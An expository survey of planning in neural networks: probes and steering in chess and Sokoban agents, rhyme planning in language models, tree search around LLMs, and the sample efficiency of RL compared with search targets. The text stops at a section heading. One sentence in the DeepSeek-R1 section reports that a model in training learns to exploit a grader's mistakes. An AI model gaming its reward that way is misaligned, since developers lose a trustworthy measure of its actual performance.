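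When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten positions, it gave the right move 93 per cent of the visits on average, so training had not favoured the quiet moves. A network can evidently represent the right continuation, use it in part, and still play something else. Wrong moves are therefore poor evidence that a network has no look-ahead.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

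Most of the chess interventions remove information about a future move and check whether the current move gets worse. A more demanding test is to write a different plan into a network and see whether it follows that plan. Researchers have done this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes four boxes onto four targets. The worker cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

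The network they study is DRC, which Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. Its three layers run three times per step, and it is recurrent, so it carries memory from one step to the next. This gives it more room to plan than a single pass through Leela. It learned from rewards alone, without outer search or a built-in model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the worker will next step onto each square and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either prediction can also be "never". Each probe uses only the activations at its own square, and together the predictions form a map of the intended routes. In the published examples, routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaces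 a blocked route with a longer one.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. At each step they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route. At first they also added a vector pointing down the long route. The worker then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layout. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30 per cent of levels on average, but results varied widely between trials. Sending a box the long way worked in 56 to 81 per cent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random vectors. A probe that had only picked up a correlation would not have given them this control over whole episodes.

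The result is less clear on harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network with 1.29 million parameters and tested 24,000 cases from a standard set of hard levels. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the network pushed it in the new direction in 49 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them. Changing the worker's planned direction had the intended effect only 7 per cent of the time. This test differs considerably from that of Bush and colleagues, who kept up their intervention on simple levels made for the purpose. Even so, the plan for the boxes seems to control the network much more than the plan for the worker.

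### Thinking steps and pacing

The Sokoban network also benefits from more test-time compute. Researchers give it "thinking steps" by showing it the first position several times before letting it move. Six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7 per cent, but the gain shrinks slightly beyond 16. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan they could read from the activations became longer and more accurate during these steps. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto its target about four steps too early and blocked the other boxes.

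Bush and colleagues saved copies of their network throughout early training. Copies with clearer plans gained more from thinking steps than those with poorly formed plans, which gained little. This links the plans to the benefit, though training could simply improve both.

The network also learned to create its own thinking time. Early in a level, the worker sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Plans also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Some circles may be accidents, but most appear to give the network time to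 think.

Whether this amounts to search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found strong evidence for plans, but no representation of a plan's value and no sign of two competing plans held at once. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to bidirectional search in examples where routes grow from both ends and are revised. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) continues this work by describing the mechanism such a network uses to plan.

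The planning also has a limit. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could accept larger levels, then tested it on long, simple zigzag corridors. It solved them up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, no matter how many thinking steps it had. A general search procedure should be able to search further when given more time. But the new output stage only approximated the original, so it may have contributed to the failures.

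### Rhymes planned in advance

Language models have a related problem when they write a rhyming couplet, because a model that considered only the next word might reach the end of the second line with no word that fits. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model contribute to its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. The finding is also evidence against the view that a model trained to predict the next token can look only one token ahead.

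Later studies have looked for the same behaviour in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests whether a model represents the coming rhyme at the end of the first line (forward planning) and chooses the words in between to lead to that rhyme (backward planning). It requires evidence of both, and reports implicit planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Other work finds less evidence of look-ahead in small models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break, before the second line begins. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model gave a clear signal, and for models of up to 8 billion parameters the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero.

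*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used an intervention much like the one in Sokoban. It steered Qwen-3 models towards a different rhyme by changing their internal features, and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models often ended the line with the new rhyme. The words in between changed as well. When the study gave the model those words without steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, a somewhat inflated figure because the test used only couplets the model had rhymed successfully. If the model had chosen those words to prepare the new rhyme, they should have led it towards that rhyme. The study concludes that these models plan forwards but not backwards, which on a strict reading conflicts with *What's the plan?*.

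The methods carry over well from games to language. In both, researchers decode a future move or word from the activations, change it, and check whether the output changes to match. The range of the planning is also similar, since a rhyme is one line away and Leela's look-ahead fades after a few moves. But the tasks are quite different. A couplet has no opponent, and many wordings lead to the same rhyme, while a chess sacrifice fails if the player overlooks one reply.

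None of these studies shows a language model using a general search procedure inside the network, meaning one that can take an arbitrary problem, generate several courses of action, estimate the outcome of each and choose the best. The evidence for such a procedure in Leela and the Sokoban network is also incomplete, so researchers don't yet have a fully worked-out example from games to look for in larger models.

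A model's written plans can't show whether it looks ahead internally. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a game of Xs and Os on a 3×3 board. In one position, the model wrote that its opponent would have to block at a certain square, and then chose the best move, but it also miscounted the pieces and misread the rows. In another, it claimed that only one square was empty when six were, and again chose the best move. According to the paper, this is more consistent with the model picking up useful features of the prompt than with it searching the actual board.

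## Tree search around a language model

In AlphaZero, a program outside the network does most of the searching, so the system doesn't depend on how far the network can look ahead in one forward pass. Researchers have tried the same arrangement with language models. The outside program stores a tree of partial answers, runs the model to write continuations, scores them, and uses the scores to decide which partial answer to extend next. This has greatly raised success rates on some tasks, but on others it has done no better than writing several complete answers and picking one.

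### Nodes, priors and values

The rules of Go define a move, but an experimenter applying tree search to text has to decide how much text counts as one. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried both single tokens and whole sentences in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. With tokens, the program can work from a list of 50 continuations and read their probabilities from the model, but the tree becomes very deep. Fifty choices at each of 64 tokens give 50⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁰⁹, possible replies, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would give about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, far more than Go's 10³⁶⁰. With sentences, the tree for a school mathematics problem is at most eight levels deep, but the program can't list every possible next sentence, so it samples a few from the model.

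*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) recommends steps small enough for the model to write varied and promising candidates, but large enough for it to judge whether a candidate helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too long to write coherently at once.

The search also needs a prior for each candidate. A sampled sentence has no ready-made entry in a list of move probabilities, so some programs build the prior from scores. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, use

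P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

where Q(a) is the grade that a reward model (a network trained to grade answers) gives to candidate a, and the sum runs over all the candidates at that node. If one candidate has a grade of 1 and the other a grade of 0, their priors are 0.73 and 0.27. In Go, a move can have a high prior but a poor value. Here the prior only repeats the grade in a weaker form.

Researchers have estimated the value of an unfinished answer in three ways. They prompt the language model to judge its own work so far, train a separate network on earlier attempts with known outcomes, or have the model finish the answer several times and count the successes.

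### What Go provides

Tree search benefits from five features of Go. A player can place a stone on at most 361 points each turn, and the program can list every legal move. With so few moves, the search can try the same one hundreds of times, until its average value settles. The program can also use the rules to calculate exactly which position follows each move. A value network can learn to judge unfinished games, and every game ends in a clear result against which its estimates can be checked.

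Tree search over text has an exact simulator for the text itself, but not for what the text is about. The state after a new sentence is the old text with that sentence added, so the simulator can correctly add "so x = 4" to a solution whether or not x is 4. A false step in a written argument can stay unnoticed until the end, whereas an illegal move in Go fails at once.

The endless supply of possible sentences causes a more immediate problem, because it removes the repeated visits that MCTS relies on.

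### When every child is new

PUCT's exploration bonus, c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), depends on visit counts. Suppose the program samples fresh sentences each time it reaches a node. It has never visited any of them, so N(s,a) is 0 for every candidate and the bonus becomes

c · √N(s) · P(s,a)

The factor c · √N(s) is the same for all the candidates, so it doesn't affect their order, and none of them has an average value from earlier simulations. The search therefore picks the candidate with the highest prior. If the prior comes from the language model, this is the sentence the model was most likely to write anyway.

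If the search never visits a move twice, the bonus no longer steers it towards neglected moves. AlphaZero uses each move's share of the visits to pick its move and train its policy. These shares become useless too, because if 100 simulations go through 100 different sentences, each sentence gets 1 per cent.

Sampled sentences rarely repeat exactly because they are long. If two samples agreed on each token with probability 0.8, they would match on all of a 20-token sentence only about 1 per cent of the time.

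Jang makes this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He says that a language model will most likely never sample the same child more than once, so PUCT's bonus is probably the wrong guide. He also suspects that PUCT may be too greedy, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help to solve the problem. But he does not rule search out. He thought the host, Dwarkesh Patel, went too far in suggesting that there was "no way" to improve a single step of reasoning without solving the whole problem, and he pointed to work that adapts MCTS to continuous control, where the possible actions are also endless. He expects researchers to return to forward search in some form. He thinks it suits mathematics better than business negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and see which paths look good.

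The usual fix is to sample a fixed number of sentences when the search first reaches a node and treat them as the only legal moves. This makes repeated visits possible again, so the formula works as intended, but the search can no longer find a good step that wasn't in the sample. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of this limit on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their AlphaZero-style search solved 42 per cent of the puzzles with up to 6 candidates per node, 63 per cent with 20, and 75 per cent with 50. Sampling ten complete answers without a tree and combining them solved 53 per cent, more than the tree search with up to 6 candidates.

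### Tree of Thoughts and its successors

Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search, which does not use visit counts, and left MCTS for future work. They tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles, with one equation as each step. At every level, the model proposed next equations and then judged three times whether each could still lead to 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the best five for the next level.

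Tree search solved 74 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 4 per cent for a single chain of thought and 9 per cent for a majority vote over 100 chains. About 60 per cent of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, so checking early helped a lot. Voting did badly because a wrong answer can easily outnumber a rare right one. With a checker to pick out any correct answer among the 100 chains, the success rate would have been 49 per cent. Such a checker is trivial to write for this puzzle.

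The tree also used more model calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search used about 70 nodes with four calls each, or 280 calls per puzzle, though each call wrote less than a full solution. The Game of 24 is also unusually close to a board game. Four numbers allow at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, so an ordinary program could try all 3,888 or fewer sequences instantly.

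Feng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving sampling about as many tokens as tree search. They used small models with a trained value network and tested them on school mathematics (GSM8K), the Game of 24, logic puzzles and chess endgames. The table gives the percentage of successes, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

| Task | Sampling, majority vote | Sampling, graded | AlphaZero-style search |
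|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 46.8 (500) | 52.3 (500) | 51.9 (561) |
| Game of 24 | 14.6 (684) | 50.6 (684) | 63.3 (412) |
| Logic puzzles | 61.1 (273) | 83.2 (273) | 99.4 (190) |
| Chess endgames | – | 73.8 (782) | 96.9 (797) |

In the "graded" column, a trained reward model weighted the votes, except in chess, where the best sampled attempt counted. Much of the improvement over plain voting comes from this grading, which doesn't require tree search. In the Game of 24, grading adds 36 percentage points, and tree search adds another 13 while using fewer tokens. In school mathematics, grading adds 5 to 6 points and tree search adds nothing.

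Tree search helped on the three tasks with short moves and strict rules. School mathematics in ordinary prose has neither, and Feng and colleagues were surprised at how well simple sampling did on it when both methods used the same number of tokens. They think sampling did better partly because a tree with six candidates per node covers fewer possible solutions.

### A language model as its own chess engine

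Experiments with board games written as text keep most of the conditions of ordinary Go but replace the exact simulator with a learned one. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer only on game records in text form. It learned chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the next position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each, so it can serve as simulator, prior and value function.

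In "external" planning, an MCTS program runs this model at every node. Schultz and colleagues estimated the chess ratings below by anchoring them to published ratings of Stockfish at various strengths.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

From 100 simulations onwards, each doubling of the number of simulations adds about 50 points. Search also helped in the other games. However, the point scale comes from fast games, and Schultz and colleagues warn that their search is too slow to play at that speed.

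The learned simulator updated the board correctly in practically all positions from Lichess puzzles, and in 99.6 per cent of randomly generated positions that would never occur in a real game. If the model's output was badly formatted, the program gave that node a value of minus infinity and searched elsewhere. This check would have missed a well-formatted but wrong position, so the method relies on such errors being rare. For Hex, the program used an ordinary game engine instead, because the model had not learned to track positions well enough.

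In "internal" planning, the model itself writes out the search tree in a single call. Schultz and colleagues trained it on written-out trees with positions evaluated by Stockfish or a similar engine. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many levels to search. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 test positions, and its rating rose with the size of the tree. In one published example, its immediate choice was wrong, but it switched to the only winning move after writing out the three most promising lines.

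Reasoning models also search in writing, but they can vary their method, whereas Schultz and colleagues taught their model a fixed procedure. Strong engines had already labelled the training positions with good values, so both kinds of planning began with an accurate value function, which is much harder to obtain for reasoning in prose.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

DeepSeek tried to do without such a teacher. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model, describes an early attempt to copy AlphaZero's whole training loop. The researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps, then searched for answers using MCTS guided by a pre-trained value model. They trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

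The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports two problems with scaling up Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The number of possible continuations was far larger than in chess, so the researchers capped how far the search could extend each node, which left the model stuck in local optima, meaning answers that no small change would improve. They also couldn't train a value model accurate enough to guide each step, so they couldn't reproduce AlphaGo's loop, in which the search and the model improve each other. The paper concludes that MCTS can help at test time when a good value model already exists, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own search remains a major challenge.

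The same appendix explains why grading individual steps is hard. In general reasoning, it is unclear where one step ends and the next begins. Automatic judgements of whether a step is correct may be poor, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at scale. A model in training also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek dropped step-level grading from its main method and rewarded correct final answers instead.

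This account deserves some weight because the group had the resources to make the method work and strong reasons to want it to. But the account gives no measurements, so we can't tell which of the two problems contributed more to the failure. The researchers say that their failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

### Search with a fixed number of tokens

Two papers from 2026 report how tree search performs under a strict limit on output tokens per problem. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran two existing methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem.

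The MCTS method often ran out of tokens before it had finished an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an answer on only 26 per cent of problems with 3,000 tokens, and on 69 per cent with 10,000. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 23 to 46 per cent over the same range. At 3,000 tokens it finished an answer on 29 per cent of problems, and about four in five of those answers were right, so its low accuracy came mainly from failing to finish. A search needs many visits before its averages are reliable, and a small budget runs out while its choices are still close to random.

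The other method tries to handle the endless variety of sentences by merging steps that mean nearly the same thing. It compares the numbers the model uses to represent two steps, and if their similarity exceeds 0.75, it keeps one step and permanently discards the unexplored branches of the other. This produced first answers quickly, but the smaller model represented even quite different steps as similar. On GSM8K, the search ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, so extra tokens could not help. Merging paraphrases is a sensible way to recover repeated visits, but the program has to identify which differences in wording matter, and this can be as hard as judging the steps.

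Mahila and colleagues didn't compare either method with sampling and voting. Miyamoto and colleagues did include repeated sampling, using the reward model's grades to choose the final answer. They also designed a version of MCTS that takes account of the remaining token budget. It multiplies the exploration bonus by the fraction of tokens left, and adds a growing reward for depth to push the search towards finishing answers.

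Their program doesn't fix the set of candidates permanently. At each node, "write a new candidate" competes with the existing ones, and its score is

average grade + (fraction of tokens left) · (variance of the grades)

Early in the search, the program is more likely to try a new candidate when the grades differ widely. Near the end, it mostly keeps to the candidates it already has.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. MATH here means only the hardest level of MATH-500, and AIME means the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

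| Model and test | Repeated sampling | Plain MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 66.6 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH | 76.5 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

Plain MCTS was worse than repeated sampling in five of the six rows. The budget-guided version was better in all six, but only by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The two AIME years have 60 problems in total, so the gain in the last row amounts to fewer than two problems.

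Even this small advantage depends partly on what the budget counts. It includes the tokens that the language model writes but not the computation used by the reward model, which has 7 billion parameters and is about as large as two of the three models it grades. Tree search needs a grade for every new step, while repeated sampling needs one only for each finished answer. With all the computation included, the advantage could shrink or disappear. Miyamoto and colleagues leave this for future work.

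They also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode because it would have used up much of the budget. This makes the comparison between search methods cleaner, but it leaves out the strongest alternative to tree search, a reasoning model that spends the same number of tokens on one long chain of thought. None of the trials described here makes that comparison.

### AlphaProof and the formal checker

In mathematics, researchers can restore several of Go's conditions by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. A Lean proof is a series of commands, and after each one the software either rejects it or reports exactly what remains to be proved. A search can use these remaining goals as its nodes. When none are left, the proof is correct, so there is no need to trust a grader.

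Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a pre-trained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm and works in Lean. Together with AlphaGeometry, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof network with 3 billion parameters. To train it, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues had another model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements.

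A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training. Even if the translation differs from the original problem, Lean can check a proof of the formal statement, so the network still gets a valid training signal. At the Olympiad, however, a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points.

Lean doesn't restore all five conditions. A command is still text and may contain a newly invented formula or intermediate claim, so the possible moves remain endless. AlphaProof succeeded anyway, which suggests that a short list of legal moves isn't essential. But we can't tell from its Olympiad score how much the tree search contributed, because the system also had an enormous supply of training problems. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers acknowledge that AlphaProof has limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

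### Judging unfinished work

The value function has the best experimental evidence of Go's five conditions, because Feng and colleagues isolated its effect. They changed only the source of the values, and kept the same breadth-first search and the same fine-tuned Llama 2 model to propose steps.

| Source of values | School mathematics | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
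| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Trained value network | 52.5% | 64.8% |

Search with poor values did worse than no search. The trained network had the same 7-billion-parameter base as the model in the second row, but it had learned from attempts with known outcomes. It beat the prompted judgements of GPT-3.5, a much stronger model.

Miyamoto and colleagues provide further evidence from a test of their method on 120 university physics questions. They had no reward model that could grade partial solutions, so they had the language model finish each one five times and used the share of correct final answers as its value. This gave the search access to the reference answers, so the scores are a poor guide to how it would perform on new questions. But with these nearly ideal value estimates, plain MCTS solved 23.7 per cent of the questions with Qwen2.5, compared with 14.7 per cent for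 repeated sampling, and 32.6 per cent with Qwen3, compared with 24.0 per cent. In mathematics, the same search had mostly done worse than repeated sampling. The reward model there gave nearly all-or-nothing grades, which could rule out bad steps but hardly ranked the good ones.

Repeated visits and an exact simulator seem easier to replace. Sampling a fixed set of candidates lets the search revisit them, though it covers fewer options, and the chess model's learned simulator was accurate enough for search to keep adding Elo. Knowing the final result for certain matters mainly because researchers can use it to train and correct the value function, but it isn't enough by itself. Feng and colleagues trained a decent value network using the known answers to GSM8K problems, yet their tree search did no better than graded sampling with the same number of tokens.

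The likely reason is that those answers are so short. AlphaGo's value network was useful because it replaced playouts that took far more compute. A typical GSM8K solution takes about 100 tokens, so finishing it and grading the result takes almost as little compute as judging it halfway. A good value function should be much more useful for judging a partial proof or program that takes 100,000 tokens to complete, but it is also harder to train, because each finished attempt takes more compute and still provides only one result. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design a good value function for ordinary conversation, which has no final result to check.

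## Search as a teacher compared with reward at the end

In AlphaZero, tree search also trains the policy network by providing a target at every move, while a language model trained with verifiable rewards gets one result for a whole text. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that this difference makes AlphaZero's training far more sample-efficient, and Jang illustrates why with an example.

### One useful move in 30,000

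Jang imagines two equally strong Go players who play 100 games of 300 moves each, with one player winning 51. In 99 of the games, both play as they normally do. In the remaining game, the winner happens to find a better move than it would normally play. If the policy is trained to imitate the winners, only one of the 30,000 moves provides a useful training signal, or one of the 15,000 that the winners made. Imitating the winners' other moves leaves the policy unchanged on average but adds noise to any single batch.

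The score doesn't show that anyone found a better move. In 100 games between equal players, chance alone typically moves the number of wins by about five. Distinguishing a true win rate of 51 per cent from 50 takes around 10,000 games, or 3 million moves.

Learning from results can work, and Jang doesn't claim otherwise. Over millions of games, the signal from useful moves accumulates, and the first AlphaGo's policy network improved this way. The difficulty is that this signal has to outweigh a lot of noise.

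### Baselines and advantages

Researchers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline b from the result R. Each move then changes the network's weights ρ in proportion to

(R − b) · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A constant b doesn't alter the average update. The probabilities of all the possible moves add up to 1, so the extra pushes up and down cancel. It does alter the variance. For a neutral move, one that has no bearing on the result, the variance is proportional to the average of (R − b)². If the network wins a share p of its games, this average is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with b = p, so the baseline multiplies the noise by 1 − p. That halves it at a win rate of 50 per cent and cuts it to a tenth at 90 per cent. At 1 per cent it makes almost no difference.

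A single baseline still pushes all of a player's moves in a game in the same direction. To tell them apart, the program needs the advantage of each move,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected result from the position and Q(s,a) the expected result after the move. Neutral moves have an advantage of zero. If the one good move in Jang's example raised the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, its advantage is 0.1, and with perfect estimates the other 29,999 moves would drop out of the update.

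The estimates are never perfect, and an error of 0.1 here would be as large as the effect. Researchers often obtain them by temporal-difference learning, which trains the estimate for each position to agree with the estimate for the next one, so that the game's final result influences the estimates for earlier positions.

Tree search looks for a better move in each position, so there is no need to work out which moves won the game. Jang compares this to DAgger, a robotics method in which an expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached. For example, the expert would show a self-driving car that has drifted off the road how to steer back, which recordings of perfect driving would not contain.

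The expert can be another trained player instead of a search. For games like StarCraft, which are hard to search, Jang describes using reinforcement learning to train one player to beat a fixed opponent, then using the trained player's moves as labels for a second player. The second player gets a target at every move, though the first had to learn from game results.

### Bits per sample

Patel made a more general version of the argument in a blog post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Suppose a model has a probability p of giving the right answer. Seeing the correct answer gives it −log₂ p bits of information. Learning only whether its own attempt was right gives, on average,

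−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which can never exceed 1.

| Chance of success | Correct answer | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The first row roughly describes an untrained language model guessing the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same compute, so a model that started there would spend most of its training in the upper rows. Self-play keeps a Go program near the fourth row, because it wins half its games against an equal opponent.

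An earlier version of the post counted the rarity of successes as a further problem, but a reader pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the formula already averages over successes and failures. The remaining problem is that the information is spread unevenly across attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a success carries 16.6 bits and a failure about 0.00001, and the model needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

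The arithmetic is right, but the first row describes a situation that language-model training mostly avoids, because pretraining on text comes first and researchers choose problems that the model sometimes solves. At a success rate of 76 per cent, learning whether an attempt passed or failed provides 0.80 bits of information, while seeing the correct answer provides only 0.40.

Reinforcement learning is again at a disadvantage when information is counted per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a token of text carries up to 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. At the lower rate, 10,000 tokens of text would carry about 30,000 bits, while a reasoning chain of the same length with one result at the end carries at most 1 bit.

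When the model never succeeds, the problem is as bad as Patel says. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. In a small example from *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a model assigns words to categories. With a reward only for exact matches, its average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes. With partial credit for answers close in meaning to those of a "parent" model, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards are on different scales, so the results show that one model learned and the other didn't, but not how much their accuracy differed.

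### What a soft target contains

AlphaZero trains on the search's whole distribution of visits (a soft target), not just the move it played. Jang says this gives far more information per sample, but he measures that information by the distribution's entropy, which is the wrong measure. A search that spread its visits evenly over 361 moves would produce a target with the maximum entropy, 8.5 bits, and no guidance about what to play.

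It makes more sense to measure how far the target π is from the network's present output p:

Σ π(a) log₂(π(a) / p(a))

If the search raises one move's probability from 0.10 to 0.50 and the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence of the search's probabilities from the network's output is 0.74 bits. A target that named only that move would have zero entropy, but its divergence from the network's output would be 3.3 bits, and it would overstate how strongly the search favored the move.

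Soft targets help because they remove noise. If the program drew one move at random in proportion to visits and trained on that, the average update would be the same, but individual updates would vary much more. Jang suggests testing how much this matters by retraining the network on the selected moves alone, but he doesn't report running the experiment.

Even the better formula measures only how much the search's target differs from the network's output, and that difference can be large when bad value estimates have led the search to a wrong target. Counting bits also leaves out most of what a search contributes, which is computation. Apart from random noise, the rules and the network's weights already determine what the search will find, so it adds no new information in the strict sense.

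### Fewer bits on the right subject

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had accepted the argument that rewards carry little information, and was puzzled that reinforcement learning on language models works so well, sometimes with clear gains in as few as ten training steps. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative, he proposes that the few bits in a reward are all about whether the model succeeded, while most of the many bits from pretraining are unrelated to the task. The reward's few bits are enough if pretraining has brought the model close to the desired behaviour. AlphaZero started from random weights and had to get all its knowledge from play, which on Millidge's account is why learning from scratch takes so many games.

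He supports this by observing that reinforcement learning beats repeatedly training a model on its own successful answers, although the second method has a target at every token. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because with a reward of 1 or 0, no baseline and fresh attempts, the policy-gradient update is the same as imitating the successes. Reinforcement learning's advantage must come from something else, such as learning from failures or using fresher attempts.

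Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested the idea by limiting how much a model could change. They froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in all, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The model scored 91 per cent with reinforcement learning and 83 per cent with supervised training on worked solutions. With 120 added numbers, the scores were 95 and 84 per cent. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits.

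The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in this experiment and 88.2 per cent in a later table. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that the supervised solutions were not the model's own, which could account for part of the gap. Still, very little information can be enough to bring out an ability a model nearly has, but the experiment can't show whether it would be enough to teach a new one.

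### Go without tree search

If a search at every move were essential, nobody could train a good Go player without one. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, tried it. Their program, QZero, starts from random weights and has one network, which estimates the value Q of each of the 362 possible moves, including a pass. It plays itself, stores up to 300 million moves in a buffer, and trains on random samples from it. The target for a move is

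r − Σ π(a′) · (Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′))

where r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, s′ is the position after the move, and the sum runs over the opponent's replies a′. The minus sign in front is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player. The term with α, a constant, keeps play varied.

These targets are worthless at first because they come from an untrained network. In three attempts to start this way, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Liu and Wang then began training with the final results of games as targets, and all three attempts succeeded. This fits Jang's advice to get the value estimates working before investing in search.

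Training QZero took five months on seven RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, or about 25,000 GPU-hours. It then reached a rank of 5 dan on an online platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. When they call this comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo without search, which is rated at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 without search. As far as ratings from such different sources can be compared, QZero would beat that network in about one game out of 300.

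QZero used about twice the GPU-hours that Jang lists for KataGo, on slower cards, and ended up far weaker. This suggests that learning from search is more efficient than learning from reward at the end, but the comparison isn't controlled. KataGo had many other refinements, Liu and Wang spent the first two months adjusting QZero's settings, and QZero was still improving when they tested it. Liu and Wang leave open which approach uses compute better.

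QZero also doesn't show that a reward at the end is enough, because after the opening stage each move has its own target, calculated from the network's estimates for the next position. A target for every move can come from tree search or from a value function trained on its own later estimates, but most reinforcement learning on language models uses neither.

### Imitating a search's result or its record

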